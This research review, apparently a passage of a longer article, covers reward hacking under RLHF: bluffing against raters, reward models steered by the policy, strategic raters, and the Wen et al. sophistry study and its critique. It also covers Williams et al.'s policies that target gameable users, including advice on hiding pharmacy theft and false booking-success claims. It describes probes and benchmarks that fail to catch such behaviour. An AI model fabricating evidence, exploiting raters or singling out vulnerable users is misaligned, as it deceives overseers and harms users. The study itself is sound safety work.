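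Both studies define the truth as a model's score, so they measure how far the training reward departs from the human reward but leave out the raters' own mistakes.

### A rater who checks some of the answers

A fixed evaluator is not always easy to exploit. In an example with invented numbers, a policy faces programming problems that it cannot solve. It can answer "I could not solve it", which the rater approves 20% of the time, or it can bluff with a program that looks right. The rater decides whether to check before reading the answer. Checking always exposes a bluff, and the rater approves every bluff they don't check. A check lowers the rater's payoff by 1, and approving a bluff lowers it by 10.

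| | Rater checks | Rater does not check |
|---|---|---|
| Policy admits failure | Approval 20%, rater loses 1 | Approval 20%, rater loses 0 |
| Policy bluffs | Approval 0%, rater loses 1 | Approval 100%, rater loses 10 |

Suppose the rater checks a fixed 40% of the answers. A bluff then wins approval 60% of the time and an admission wins it 20% of the time, so the policy learns to always bluff. The rater loses an average of $0.4 \times 1 + 0.6 \times 10 = 6.4$ per answer.

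If both sides adjust until neither can gain by changing alone, the game reaches its mixed equilibrium, in which both players randomise. The policy does equally well with either answer when a bluff also wins approval 20% of the time, which happens when the rater checks 80% of the answers. The rater loses 1 by checking an answer and, on average, 10 times the share of bluffs by skipping the check, so the two losses are equal when 10% of answers are bluffs. The rater's average loss per answer is then 0.8 from checks plus $0.2 \times 0.1 \times 10 = 0.2$ from accepted bluffs, or 1 in total.

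Each player's equilibrium rate depends on the other player's payoffs. If an accepted bluff lowered the evaluator's payoff by 100 instead of 10, equilibrium bluffing would drop to 1%, but checking would stay at 80%.

A rater who commits in advance to checking just over 80% of the answers does better still. Bluffing then earns the policy slightly less than admitting failure, so its best response is never to bluff. The rater loses about 0.8, all of it from checking. This rule is as fixed as the 40% rule, which failed because the rater checked too few answers.

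The rater has to keep to its commitment, though. Once bluffing stops, checks look wasteful, and a rater free to adapt would drop them. If the two sides take turns switching to whatever works best against the other's last move, the rater stops checking, the policy starts bluffing, the rater checks everything, the policy stops bluffing, and the cycle repeats. Over these four steps the rater loses 0, 10, 1 and 1, an average of 3. This slow adaptation beats the 40% rule here but does much worse than a well-chosen fixed rate.

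Real training would also change the model's behavior more gradually around the 80% mark. Under the drift penalty, training multiplies the odds of a bluff against an admission by $e^{\text{(difference in reward)}/\beta}$. With $\beta = 0.05$ and a starting model that bluffs half the time, if the rater checks 81% of the answers, the model still bluffs 45% of the time and the rater loses about 1.7. Checking 95% reduces bluffs to 5% and the loss to just under 1, so most of the advantage over checking everything disappears.

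Random checks also work only if the policy cannot tell which answers the rater will check. Pásztor and colleagues note that the player who moves first gains nothing by randomising if the second player sees the actual move before responding. A policy that could recognise the unchecked 19% would bluff only on those, leaving the rater with a loss of $0.81 + 1.9 = 2.71$. The rater would then do best to check everything, for a loss of 1.

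Approving more admissions of failure would reduce the checking needed. If raters approve 50% of them, checking just over half the answers is enough. But the policy would then have a reason to give up on problems it might have solved. If it has a 40% chance of a correct solution and raters always catch its wrong ones, admitting failure has a higher expected reward than trying. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes an extreme case in legal reasoning, where the reward measured surface features of the answer and did not penalize abstaining, so non-committal answers were optimal. Training raised that reward without making the answers more accurate.

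### Retraining between rounds

When developers retrain a reward model, they can add comparisons of the very answers that exploited it. Gao and colleagues used their curve to estimate how much this helps. Suppose a run covers a total distance $d$ in $k$ equal stages, with a fresh reward model for each stage and the same constants throughout. The final true score is then

$$R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b\log d + b \log k)$$

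The gain from retraining is $b\,d \log k$, so going from one round to two adds as much as going from two to four.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of RLHF on a 410-million-parameter policy, with a 7-billion-parameter reward model in place of human labellers. In the first round, the true score fell below zero once the divergence passed about 200. By the fourth round, the true score stayed above zero even at high divergence in runs that reset the policy to its original state each time. The gains faded after the third round, and a small amount of overoptimisation remained whatever they tried.

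Pooling the comparisons from every round worked better than using only the latest ones, perhaps because the old comparisons stop old exploits from returning. Restarting the policy also worked better than continuing to train the one from the previous round. If that policy had already overoptimised, retraining the reward model did not fix the problem, and the policy's average true score never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds.

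That result does not fit easily with Gao and colleagues' estimate, which assumes that the policy does carry over from stage to stage. The difference may arise because the estimate divides one run into short stages, whereas Wolf and colleagues trained for 6,000 steps per round, long enough to pass the peak. If so, retraining is better at preventing overoptimisation than at undoing it.

### The policy as leader

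Retraining gives the policy some influence over its future evaluator, because the new reward model learns from the policy's answers. *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) analyses this as a Stackelberg game, in which a leader moves first and a follower responds. The policy is the leader here and the reward model is the follower, whereas in the checking example the leader was the rater, who committed to a rate.

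Let $\theta$ be the policy's parameters and $\phi$ the reward model's. For any policy, retraining produces the parameters $\phi^*(\theta)$ that best fit the raters' judgements of that policy's answers. Let $J(\theta, \phi)$ be the usual training objective, the average score minus the drift penalty. A policy that took retraining into account would maximise $F(\theta) = J(\theta, \phi^*(\theta))$, whose gradient splits in two:

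$$\frac{dF}{d\theta} = \underbrace{\frac{\partial J}{\partial \theta}}_{\text{standard term}} + \underbrace{\frac{\partial J}{\partial \phi}\,\frac{d\phi^*}{d\theta}}_{\text{steering term}}$$

The standard term measures how a change in the answers affects their score under the present reward model. The steering term measures how the same change affects the score by altering the next reward model. Ordinary RLHF uses only the standard term. Restoring the other one is equivalent to training on an adjusted reward:

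$$\tilde r(x,y) = r(x,y) + \big\langle \bar g,\; I(x,y) \big\rangle$$

Here $I(x,y)$ is the answer's influence, the direction in which the reward model's parameters move when retraining gives the answer slightly more weight. The vector $\bar g$ is the direction that most increases the average score of the policy's answers. An answer therefore gets a bonus if retraining on it would raise the policy's scores.

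Calculating this exactly requires inverting a matrix with a row for every parameter of the reward model. Gauthier and colleagues instead consider only how retraining on an answer would change that answer's own score. If $U(x,y)$ is the value that people assign to the answer and the reward model learns by minimising squared error, the correction becomes

$$-\big(r(x,y) - U(x,y)\big)\,\big\|\nabla_\phi r(x,y)\big\|^2$$

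The squared length at the end measures how easily retraining shifts the score. The correction lowers the scores of overrated answers and raises those of underrated ones. Suppose the reward model gives a bluff 6 and an honest answer 5, while people would give them 2 and 5. If the correction removes half of any overestimate, the bluff drops to $6 - 0.5 \times 4 = 4$, below the honest answer's 5.

Foresight might improve alignment because an overrated answer is worth less if the next round of retraining will lower its score, while an answer that people really value keeps its score.

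Gauthier and colleagues argue that without the steering term, training can end in "alignment collapse". The policy moves towards answers that the reward model overrates, and retraining on those answers reinforces the errors. In their milder, informal account of the mechanism, the reward model does correct each error, but by then the policy has moved on to answers about which the reward model has little data.

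They simulated both kinds of training on a ten-dimensional problem with a known best answer. Ordinary training approached that answer and then drifted away, while training with the correction reached it. Widening the reward model's two layers from 32 units to 256 largely eliminated the collapse. Training the reward model on the full history instead of the last 50 samples also brought ordinary training close to the best answer, in line with Wolf and colleagues' result on pooled comparisons. A developer might therefore get much of the benefit without computing any steering term.

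The language-model experiment used Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct as the policy. It wrote eight short answers to each of 500 prompts and trained on the one with the highest score. A frozen copy of the same model stood in for human raters, preferring whichever answer it assigned a higher probability. One version of the correction used those preferences directly. A "lookahead" version estimated the correction from how the reward model's scores had changed in its last update, so it needed no extra preferences when choosing an answer. Another language model, Qwen3.5-9B, then compared the trained policies on 817 questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions.

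| Comparison | Wins | Losses | Ties | Win rate without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct correction against ordinary training | 440 | 256 | 121 | 63.22% |
| Lookahead correction against ordinary training | 242 | 201 | 374 | 54.63% |
| Direct correction against lookahead | 446 | 232 | 139 | 65.78% |

The 63% figure probably overstates the value of foresight. The direct correction uses the stand-in rater's preferences to choose among the eight answers, and ordinary training does not, so part of the gain may come from the extra information. The stand-in is also the model the policy started from, so following its preferences may hold the policy near its starting point, as a stronger drift penalty would.

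The lookahead comparison is fairer, but its result is much weaker. Gauthier and colleagues report a p-value of 0.029 from a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would give about 0.057. Each method also had only one training run.

Foresight can also work against alignment. The full steering term includes an answer's effect on all the policy's scores, so even an overrated answer can earn a bonus if correcting it raises the scores of others. Gauthier and colleagues note that answers which push the reward model towards overestimating their reward receive such a bonus. The simplified correction avoids this by using only each answer's own score, so some of its good behaviour may come from the simplification rather than from foresight.

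A more serious failure arises when the raters are wrong. If they reliably approve a certain kind of bluff that the reward model doesn't yet score highly, retraining will raise its score, and a policy trained with foresight will produce more of it even before the retraining. Foresight brings the training reward closer to the human reward, but it doesn't bring the human reward closer to the true one. These simulations also don't show whether people would notice the bluffs, because Gao, Aouad, Wolf, Gauthier and their colleagues all used a frozen model in place of human raters.

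The derivation also assumes that the reward model's loss is strongly convex, which guarantees a single best fit. Gauthier and colleagues tested this assumption at 81 points in the ten-dimensional simulation, and it failed at all of them, so a theorem about the unique best fit does not strictly apply. Leaving out the matrix inversion changed the direction of the correction very little there, with an average cosine similarity of 0.956 (1 would mean identical directions).

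The policy needs no beliefs about retraining here, because the developers compute the correction and build it into the training algorithm. If a model worked out for itself how its answers would shape its next evaluator, that would be a case of sense 3, and the model might use that knowledge to protect an exploit.

### Raters who misreport to steer the model

Raters can also choose their labels to influence what the finished model does. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies such raters. Each rater values an answer by a weighted sum of its features, and can label comparisons as if those weights were different. A training method is strategyproof if no rater can do better by misreporting, whatever the others report.

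Existing methods let raters gain by misreporting their preferences. For example, suppose rater 1 cares only about one feature and rater 2 only about another. Answer $a$ has 0.5 of each feature, while answer $b$ has 0.75 of the first and none of the second. With honest labels, a method that maximises the raters' average satisfaction picks $a$, and each rater gets 0.5. If rater 1 pretends to dislike the second feature as strongly as rater 2 likes it, their reports on that feature cancel out. Only the first feature then counts, so the method picks $b$. Rater 1 gets 0.75 and rater 2 gets nothing, which lowers the average from 0.5 to 0.375.

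The damage can be greater with more raters. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, one strategic rater can make the policy almost arbitrarily bad by exaggerating a preference about a feature nobody cares about.

With $k$ raters, any strategyproof method, meaning one in which no rater can gain by misreporting their preferences, achieves at most $1/k$ of the best possible average satisfaction in the worst case. The proof uses the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem from voting theory, which implies that such a method must either follow one fixed rater or choose between two fixed options. For 40 raters, about as many as Ouyang and colleagues hired, the limit is 2.5%.

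Kleine Buening and colleagues therefore settle for approximate strategyproofness. They estimate each rater's weights separately and take the median weight for each feature. If three raters give a feature weights of 1, 2 and 9, the median is 2. If the third rater claimed 90 instead of 9, the median would still be 2, while the mean would rise from 4 to 31. To allow for estimation error, Kleine Buening and colleagues then choose the policy with the best worst-case result.

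If the data cover the possible policies well, the most a rater can gain by lying shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of comparisons per rater. With enough raters and enough comparisons from each, the policy also approaches the best one. This result avoids the $1/k$ limit only by assuming that the policy can vary every feature independently of the others, which is not true of length and detail, for example. It also assumes that rewards are linear in features the developer already knows, whereas a modern reward model learns its own features.

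These theorems show what strategic raters could do, but not how many raters behave this way. A paid annotator who will never use the model has little to gain from steering it. Users who rate a product they depend on have more reason to try, especially if they organise. Other researchers have proposed paying raters in ways that reward truthful reports, but Kleine Buening and colleagues consider such payments often impractical. Their median rule needs no payments, but it protects only against a minority of raters. If most raters are rushed and approve a made-up quotation, the median rater approves it too.

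## Measuring whether training makes answers harder for people to judge

To find out whether raters are approving wrong answers, a developer needs gold labels, meaning verdicts from a source much more reliable than the raters, such as experts with no time limit or a thorough set of tests. The measurement then has four steps:

1. Have the policy answer the same questions before and after RLHF.
2. Mark every answer right or wrong using the gold labels.
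3. Have raters judge the answers under a time limit, without telling them which version of the policy wrote each one or showing anyone the same question twice.
4. Compare four quantities before and after training.

The quantities to measure are correctness (the share of answers that are right), approval (the share that raters accept), rating error (the share that raters judge wrongly) and the false positive rate (the share of wrong answers that raters accept). Only approval needs no gold labels, which makes it the easiest to measure but the least informative. In the invented figures below, approval rises from 55% to 64% for three unrelated reasons.

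| | Correctness | Approval | Rating error | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50% | 55% | 35% | 40% |
| After: more answers are right | 80% | 64% | 32% | 40% |
| After: right answers are easier to recognise | 50% | 64% | 26% | 40% |
| After: wrong answers are more convincing | 50% | 64% | 44% | 58% |

A developer who tracked only approval would see all three as improvements. Rating error is also not enough to tell whether training made answers harder to judge, because it can fall when the policy gives fewer wrong answers, even if raters are as easy to fool as before.

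The false positive rate could rise even if the answers were no more persuasive, because the questions that an improved policy still gets wrong tend to be hard ones, which raters are probably worse at judging too. Comparing only the questions that both versions of the policy got wrong removes this problem.

### The experiment with real raters

Wen and colleagues made this measurement in a paper presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025. They looked for "U-Sophistry", or unintended sophistry, in which a model becomes better at misleading people although nobody set out to make it do so. Earlier researchers had mostly produced misleading models on purpose, by prompting a model to deceive, fine-tuning it on flawed code or designing a reward that invited cheating. Wen and colleagues call this "I-Sophistry", for intended. By their standard, a study of U-Sophistry must use ordinary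 rewards, training examples and prompts. Whether their own study met that standard later became the main point of dispute.

Wen and colleagues used the reading and programming tasks described earlier. The reading questions come from the QuALITY benchmark. Each originally had four options, and they kept the right one and the wrong one that had drawn the most votes. Three to five people with no time limit had supplied the gold labels. The programming problems come from the APPS benchmark, and they used its full set of tests to determine which programs were right.

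The policy for the reading task was Llama-2-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, which first learned to imitate 531 human-written answers and arguments. For the programming task, the policy was DeepSeek-Coder-7B, which first learned from 2,148 model solutions. Both then trained with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm.

For the reading task, they tried two reward models. One was task-specific, trained on people's verdicts on answers to QuALITY questions and the arguments for those answers. The other was general, trained on 38,716 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where users pick the better of two models' answers to their own prompts. For the programming task, the reward was the two-test rule described earlier.

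Thirty-five freelancers judged the reading answers. All were native English speakers, and most were teachers, writers, editors or students. They could see the passage and had three minutes per question. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering judged the programs. They had ten minutes per program and could run the code on their own tests. Wen and colleagues had hired 45 people for the reading task and 20 for the programming task, but after a training round they dropped ten from each group for low accuracy, blind agreement with the model, careless tests or verdicts that looked like ChatGPT's.

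Each task had 250 questions. Both versions of the policy were right on 100 of them, both were wrong on another 100, and only one was right on the remaining 50. Wen and colleagues then reweighted the results to match the natural mix of these cases, and they report the following changes in percentage points.

| Task and training reward | Approval | Rating error | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
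| Reading, task-specific | +6.0 | 42.9% to 58.5% (+15.6) | 41.0% to 65.1% (+24.1) |
| Reading, general | +9.4 | 40.8% to 48.2% (+7.4) | 46.7% to 70.2% (+23.5) |
| Programming, two simplest tests | +14.3 | 31.3% to 45.7% (+14.4) | 29.6% to 47.9% (+18.3) |

Correctness hardly moved in any of the three. With the general reward it went from about 52% to about 50%.

These figures can also be used to work out which kind of mistake became more common. By the identity behind Lang and colleagues' theorem, the approval rate minus the correctness rate equals the share of answers wrongly accepted minus the share wrongly rejected. Rating error is the sum of these two shares. If correctness stayed exactly level in programming, almost all of the rise in error came from accepting wrong programs. With the task-specific reading reward, wrongly accepted answers rose by about 11 points and wrongly rejected answers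 by about 5, so the raters also became worse at recognising correct answers.

Those raters were wrong 58.5% of the time, which is worse than chance because they had only two options. But they were already wrong on more than 40% of the answers before RLHF, so the experiment tested people who were close to the limit of what they could check in three minutes.

The false positive results are unlikely to be due to chance in the choice of questions, since they draw on about 100 questions per task, giving each change a standard error of roughly 7 points. Error rose for 71% of raters with the task-specific reading reward, 76% with the general one and 90% in programming (p = 0.003, 0.003 and 0.049), so a few gullible people did not drive the increase. Laziness doesn't explain it either. The reading raters used the full three minutes both before and after training, and the programming raters spent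 slightly longer on the trained policy's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests for them.

Raters chose between five levels of confidence, and Wen and colleagues counted an answer as approved only if the rater's confidence in it was above 50%, so "unsure" counted as a rejection. A programming rater who moved from unsure to 75% confident in a wrong program therefore added a full false positive, and most of the extra programming mistakes occurred at 75% confidence, not 100%. In the reading task, more raters accepted wrong answers with complete confidence.

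### What the raters fell for

Wen and colleagues read the raters' written reasons to find out why they had accepted wrong answers. The reading policy invented evidence both before and after RLHF. Before RLHF, this evidence was often irrelevant or nonsensical, and sometimes supported the other option, whereas afterwards it supported the answer the policy gave. In an argument about open-access publishing, the trained policy supplied quotations full of economic figures, and the rater wrote that the "statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct".

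The trained policy also quoted real fragments of the passage that seemed to support a wrong answer, which is harder to catch because a rater who looks up the quotation will find it. It argued for one conclusion throughout, whereas the earlier version sometimes began by defending one option and finished by defending the other. It still made errors of cause and effect, but they were less obvious.

In programming, the trained policy's wrong programs could pass all of the three to five tests a rater wrote, while the starting policy's wrong programs usually failed the first. The trained policy's code was also harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled branches and loops. Raters who could not follow the logic relied on their own simple tests, and training had rewarded programs for passing tests of that kind. The trained policy's code also had fewer of the errors that raters look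 for first, such as reading past the end of a list.

Some of this may be because the programs got better. A wrong program that used to fail everything and now handles the simple cases has improved, and it is also harder to catch. Restricting the comparison to questions that both versions got wrong doesn't remove this effect, because the wrong answers can still differ in quality. The paper gives the share of benchmark tests passed for four pairs of wrong programs. In two pairs, the trained policy's program passed more tests than the starting policy's. In the other two, it passed far fewer (26.8% against 58.3%, and 32.6% against 58.1%), yet the rater still judged it correct. Four hand-picked pairs can't show which pattern was more common, but averaging the share of tests passed over all of each policy's wrong programs would.

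### Training on the true reward, and a failed probe

Wen and colleagues also trained policies on the true reward, giving credit only for a right answer or for a program that passed every test. Raters then judged answers to a random 160 of the 250 questions. Correctness rose, approval rose slightly or fell, and the false positive rate increased much less than it had with the imperfect rewards. This is the paper's best evidence that the effect depends on the choice of reward rather than resulting from reinforcement learning in general.

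The result is easier to interpret for programming, where raters also became better calibrated. In the reading task, the true reward depended only on the chosen option, so it did nothing to improve the model's arguments. Raters found them unconvincing and often answered "unsure", which counted as a rejection. This kept the false positive rate down, mainly because the model argued badly whichever option it chose.

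Last, they tried to detect the misleading programs with a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations. Researchers had earlier tested a probe on a "sleeper agent", a model deliberately trained to write flawed programs whenever a trigger appeared in the prompt. That probe scored 99.3% on a measure where guessing scores 50%. Wen and colleagues adapted it and searched for the best settings, but on their own model it did little better than guessing.

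They conclude that a detector which works on intended sophistry may not work on the unintended kind. Their result supports this, but it doesn't show that the model holds no trace of its errors. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026), a preregistered study of invented references, adopts the narrower reading in advance, that a near-chance result means the probe failed to transfer from one task to another. There may also have been little to detect, because the sleeper agent's bad programs come with a trigger, whereas a policy shaped only by selection (sense 1) might not represent its program as wrong at all.

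### What the training code left out

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll had planned to build on this experiment. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026), they report running the original code for the reading task with the general reward and getting the same pattern in training, with the reward rising and accuracy drifting down. They then noticed that their trained policies gave the same letter about 98% of the time, A in some runs and B in others. The starting policy that came with the code already answered B on 88.5% of questions.

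They traced the problem to the code, which cut each story to 482 tokens, about a tenth of the average passage and far below the 4,096 tokens that Llama 2 can read. They gave GPT-4o the full and shortened versions, and it judged that for 86–88% of the stories the shortened version no longer settled the question. A policy that answered the other 12% or so perfectly and guessed the rest would be right about 56% of the time, unless the wording of the options gave something away. We can therefore learn very little from the finding that correctness failed to improve, since it had almost no room to do so.

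The reward model had less information, since its input included the question, the two options and the policy's argument, but no part of the story. The task-specific reward model's training examples also left out the story. In Lang and colleagues' terms, a true argument and an equally fluent false one produced the same observation, so no amount of training on that reward could favour the true one. *The Policy Cliff* (2025), a theoretical study of how policies depend on rewards, may explain the repeated letter. It proves that when several actions are equally good under a reward, an arbitrarily small change in the reward can make one of them strictly best. Because nothing tied either letter to the truth, a slight bias towards A or B would be enough to shift the whole policy to that letter.

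During this training, the policy had a few hundred words of the story, while the human raters later had the whole story and three minutes. This reverses the usual picture, in which the policy has read everything and the rater has read part of it.

Chandna and colleagues say that the paper mentions none of this. An appendix table does leave the passage out of the reward model's inputs, but it also leaves it out of the policy's inputs, so most readers would have taken the omission for shorthand.

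They then repaired the set-up by giving both the policy and the reward model the full story, which required a newer model that could handle long texts, Llama-3.1-8B. They also rewrote the prompts and had the policy reason before answering instead of after. In one further run, they kept the new model and prompts but again left out part of the story.

| Reading task, general reward | Training reward | Accuracy |
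|---|---|---|
| Original experiment | Rose | About 52% to about 50% |
| New model and prompts, text still missing | Rose | Little better than guessing |
| New model and prompts, full story | Rose | 49% to 72% |

With the full story, accuracy rose with the reward, the opposite of the original result. The policy's answers also became fairly evenly split between the two letters.

### How far the rerun goes

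Chandna and colleagues' middle run doesn't support their claim that the exploitation they saw in the original training was due entirely to the missing text. They define reward hacking as training reward rising while accuracy falls, and by that definition it had already disappeared in the middle run, when the text was still missing. Either the newer model or the new prompts had removed it. They acknowledge that they did not separate these two, and argue that the original result is fragile whichever one was responsible.

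The new prompts may have mattered a good deal. They describe a checker that marks a quotation as verified if it matches the story word for word, and they instruct the reward model not to trust unverified quotations. This precaution is sensible, but it also counters invented quotations, so the comparison isn't simply between a broken version of the experiment and a working one.

The definition is also stricter than the hypothesis Wen and colleagues set out to test. They expected approval to rise out of proportion to correctness, which can happen without correctness falling. In the middle run, the reward rose while accuracy stayed near chance. That policy might have misled people quite effectively, but nobody can tell because the rerun included no human raters.

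This gap affects the successful run too. Accuracy of 72% leaves 28% of the answers wrong, and those could have become more or less convincing. Suppose the false positive rate had risen from 46.7% to 70.2%, as it did in the original experiment with the general reward, while accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. Wrong answers that raters accept would then fall from 24% to 20% of all answers. Both papers could be right about such a model, because users would be misled less often overall but each remaining error would be much harder to catch.

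The rerun covered one of the three settings. Chandna and colleagues did not do more because each run took eight high-end graphics processors about three days. They did not retrain anything on the task-specific reward, though they point out that it has the same missing-story problem.

For programming, Chandna and colleagues inspected the data but did not rerun the training. The training code cut problem descriptions at 384 tokens, which truncated roughly a third of them, and it limited programs to the same length. The limit on program length might reward dense code, which is hard to read, so it could account for some of what the raters experienced. But the researchers say they would be somewhat surprised if it explained most of the effect. The programming reward also had no gap comparable to the missing story, since it came from running the program, although on only two tests.

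### The original authors' reply

The original authors stand by their claim. They reply that the flaws in the reward models were part of the design, because they wanted to study what happens under flawed supervision. They call the work a "model organism", a system built with a known defect so that researchers can study it. They did not prompt the model to deceive, train it on deceptive examples or reward deception as such. They argue that an exploitable reward doesn't make the exploitation intended, because otherwise exploitation of almost any learned reward would count as intended.

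They say truncation is common in popular training libraries, including the one they used. The leading laboratories may be able to afford reinforcement learning on long texts, but many other companies can't. They withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate real supervision, in which people with limited time can't check a long article against every answer.

I find this more persuasive about intent than about realism, a reader might say, and the record supports that split.

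Nothing suggests that the original authors wanted a deceptive model. But the paper describes its method as a standard RLHF pipeline, not as a model organism, and time pressure explains only part of the set-up. A hurried rater who has the passage can still check one quotation, while a reward model without the passage can't check any. The paper also reports that the people whose verdicts trained the task-specific reward model had no time limit. Nor does the raters' lack of time justify withholding the passage from the policy.

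### What survives

RLHF creates an incentive to mislead, and this is not in dispute. Lang and colleagues' theorem predicts the incentive when raters see only part of what happened. Chandna and colleagues accept that it exists and add that misleading behavior has already occurred in products trained on user feedback.

The human measurements also remain valid as a result about a particular kind of training. Policies trained against evaluators with little or no access to the truth became more convincing to people who had the passage, or could run the code, and who were trying to be right. Exploiting a reward model doesn't always fool people this way, as the policy that repeats one confident phrase shows. The lopsided answers may even have made the reading comparison cleaner, because if both versions mostly picked the same letter, the raters were in effect comparing two arguments for the same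 arbitrary choice.

The evidence doesn't show how large the effect is in ordinary training. The 24-point rise in the reading task comes from a set-up in which persuasion was almost the only way to earn more reward, and accuracy rose sharply once the model could get the answers right. The 18-point rise in programming is better supported, but it rests on ten raters and on a reward that the researchers wrote to resemble raters, without using preference data. Both policies were also small models by today's standards.

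There appears to be no published repeat of the human study as of December 2026, with or without the repairs. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) offers related evidence. After RLHF, more than 80% of its model's responses received the top rating, a 48% increase, and misleading language became more common. On a benchmark of political questions, weasel words rose by 9.8% and empty rhetoric by 6.1%, with smaller increases in unverified claims and in paltering, which means misleading people with true statements. These results don't include how often people accept wrong answers, so they can't replace a repeat of the human study.

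### How such a study goes wrong

Most of these faults are cheap to check for before anyone pays a rater.

- The policy can't know the answer. Read a sample of prompts exactly as the policy receives them, after any truncation, and try to answer them.
- The evaluator can't know the answer. Check its inputs in the same way. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) describes a fluent, cautious answer that a judge model, shown nothing else, passed in three separate runs.
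- The policy has collapsed into a habit. Count how often it gives each option, and how many of its answers break off before the end.
- Correctness had no room to rise. Train a second policy on the true reward and see how far it gets.
- The gold labels are wrong. Have someone with unlimited time recheck a sample, especially where several raters disagree with the label.
- Wrong answers have become nearly right. Where partial credit is possible, compare it before and after training.
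- Raters defer to the model. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues reanalysed an oversight method that had seemed to help and found that raters had probably answered what they knew and otherwise trusted the model. Such raters look accurate only as long as the model is.
- "Unsure" hides the result. Report the whole spread of confidence, and check whether the conclusion changes when unsure verdicts count differently.
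- The time limit produces the effect. Give some raters three minutes and others thirty.
- A single training run stands in for the method. Repeat the training with different random seeds, because more raters can only make the estimate for one policy more precise.

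## Checking whether the model treats some raters differently

Wen and colleagues' raters differed in skill, but the policy could not tell them apart, so an argument that could mislead one rater went to all of them. A chatbot that learns from its users' feedback may be able to tell its raters apart, because the person who presses thumbs-up also wrote the prompt and may have revealed their politics, their mood or how far they trust the machine. The policy can then learn to behave well with most people and badly with the few who reward it for behaving badly. This is sense 2 of playing the evaluator, in which the output varies with cues about who is judging.

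### One question, two readers

To test for sense 2, a researcher can write two versions of a prompt that differ only in what they reveal about the person asking, have the policy answer each several times, and compare the facts and advice in the answers, leaving tone aside. The researcher should also run the test on the model from before the training, since it may already have treated the two people differently.

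An average over all users can miss the effect almost entirely. Suppose 2% of users have some trait, and training raises the rate of harmful answers from 1% to 90% for them but leaves it at 1% for everyone else. The overall rate rises from 1% to 2.8%. An auditor who reads 200 random conversations would expect 2 harmful answers before training and 5 or 6 after, a difference that could easily be chance. With 50 matched pairs, the auditor would expect 45 harmful answers for users with the trait and at most one for users without it.

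Feedback from a mixed population can produce this split without anything resembling a plan. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, call users "gameable" if harmful behaviour can win their approval. Say that a harmful answer raises the rating by 3 points with a gameable user and lowers it by 5 with anyone else. If $q$ is the probability that this user is gameable, given everything in the prompt, the harmful answer pays when

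$$3q > 5(1-q), \qquad \text{that is, when} \qquad q > \tfrac{5}{8}$$

When 2% of users are gameable and no cue identifies them, the harmful answer loses 4.84 points on average, so training removes it. If a cue reliably identifies the gameable users, training removes the harmful answer for everyone except them.

### Training on simulated approval

Williams and colleagues started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chat model that had already been safety-trained. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote about 128,000 opening situations across four kinds of use. Another copy of Llama-3-8B-Instruct played the users and rated the answers from 1 to 10, except in one environment where it was too unrealistic, so GPT-4o-mini replaced it.

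In each round of training, the policy talked to the simulated users. The best-rated sixteenth of the conversations counted as thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down. The policy then trained on both sets with Kahneman–Tversky optimisation, which needs only single answers marked good or bad, not pairs. The rounds continued with the updated policy until the ratings stopped rising.

| Environment | What the users rewarded | What the policy learned |
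|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | Support for a harmful urge, such as gambling, drinking or theft | To encourage the urge and leave out its costs |
| Booking assistance | Good news about a booking, when the booking tool had failed out of their sight | To claim success, ignore the failure, or raise doubts about the trip |
| Advice on actions | Advice that led them to try something harmful, which they then enjoyed | To omit the risks, so that far more users went ahead |
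| Political questions | Agreement with the leaning their question revealed | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

In these first runs, every user was gameable. The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and grew more extreme. In one therapy conversation, a pharmacist with a lottery habit was considering selling medication from work. The trained model praised the plan and explained how to keep the theft from showing up in the inventory. Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters also became much more harmful under the same training.

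The environments differ in how closely they relate to sense 2. The booking assistant exploits a blind spot that all its users share, so it needs no information about any particular user. This blind spot is like that of the rater with the silent log in Lang and colleagues' example. The political chatbot has to infer the user's political leaning from the question before it can agree with them.

### Picking out the 2%

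Some people who talk to a chatbot about an addiction probably don't want it encouraged, so for the therapy environment Williams and colleagues mixed gameable users with users who rewarded sound advice. Each user came with a short profile, presented as the chatbot's memory of earlier conversations. The profiles described the gameable users as gullible or overdependent on the chatbot, and the others as people who made their own decisions.

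Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them while still treating the rest appropriately. Given two nearly identical profiles with different character traits, it gave sound advice to one user and harmful encouragement to the other.

The training procedure may have made this easier. It used only the highest and lowest ratings, and if it pooled all users when selecting them, the 2% could have supplied up to a third of the thumbs-up examples.

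A profile that describes a user as gullible is almost an instruction to the policy, so the researchers tried other cues, in tests where half the users could be gamed.

- When the profiles differed only in whether the user liked red or blue, the policy learned to target the users who liked red, and learned it faster than with the original profiles. The word "gullible" may have made a safety-trained model more careful at first.
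- With no profile and only faint hints in the user's message, the policy struggled to tell the groups apart in one turn but managed easily in two.
- When both groups opened with identical messages, the policy had to sort them by how the conversation went. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and in 20% of those with the others.

The colour result is the most informative about the mechanism. Liking red has nothing to do with being easy to manipulate, so the policy could not have identified its targets from general knowledge. A correlation between a word and a reward was enough. An auditor who varies only obvious traits, such as age or distress, could miss such a cue.

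Standard benchmarks missed the behaviour as well. Williams and colleagues ran their trained models on two public tests of sycophancy and one of toxic language. Scores often did not change even for models trained only on gameable users, and the model trained with 2% gameable users scored no differently from the original. The benchmark prompts do not contain the cues that trigger the behaviour.

### What the model wrote in its scratchpad

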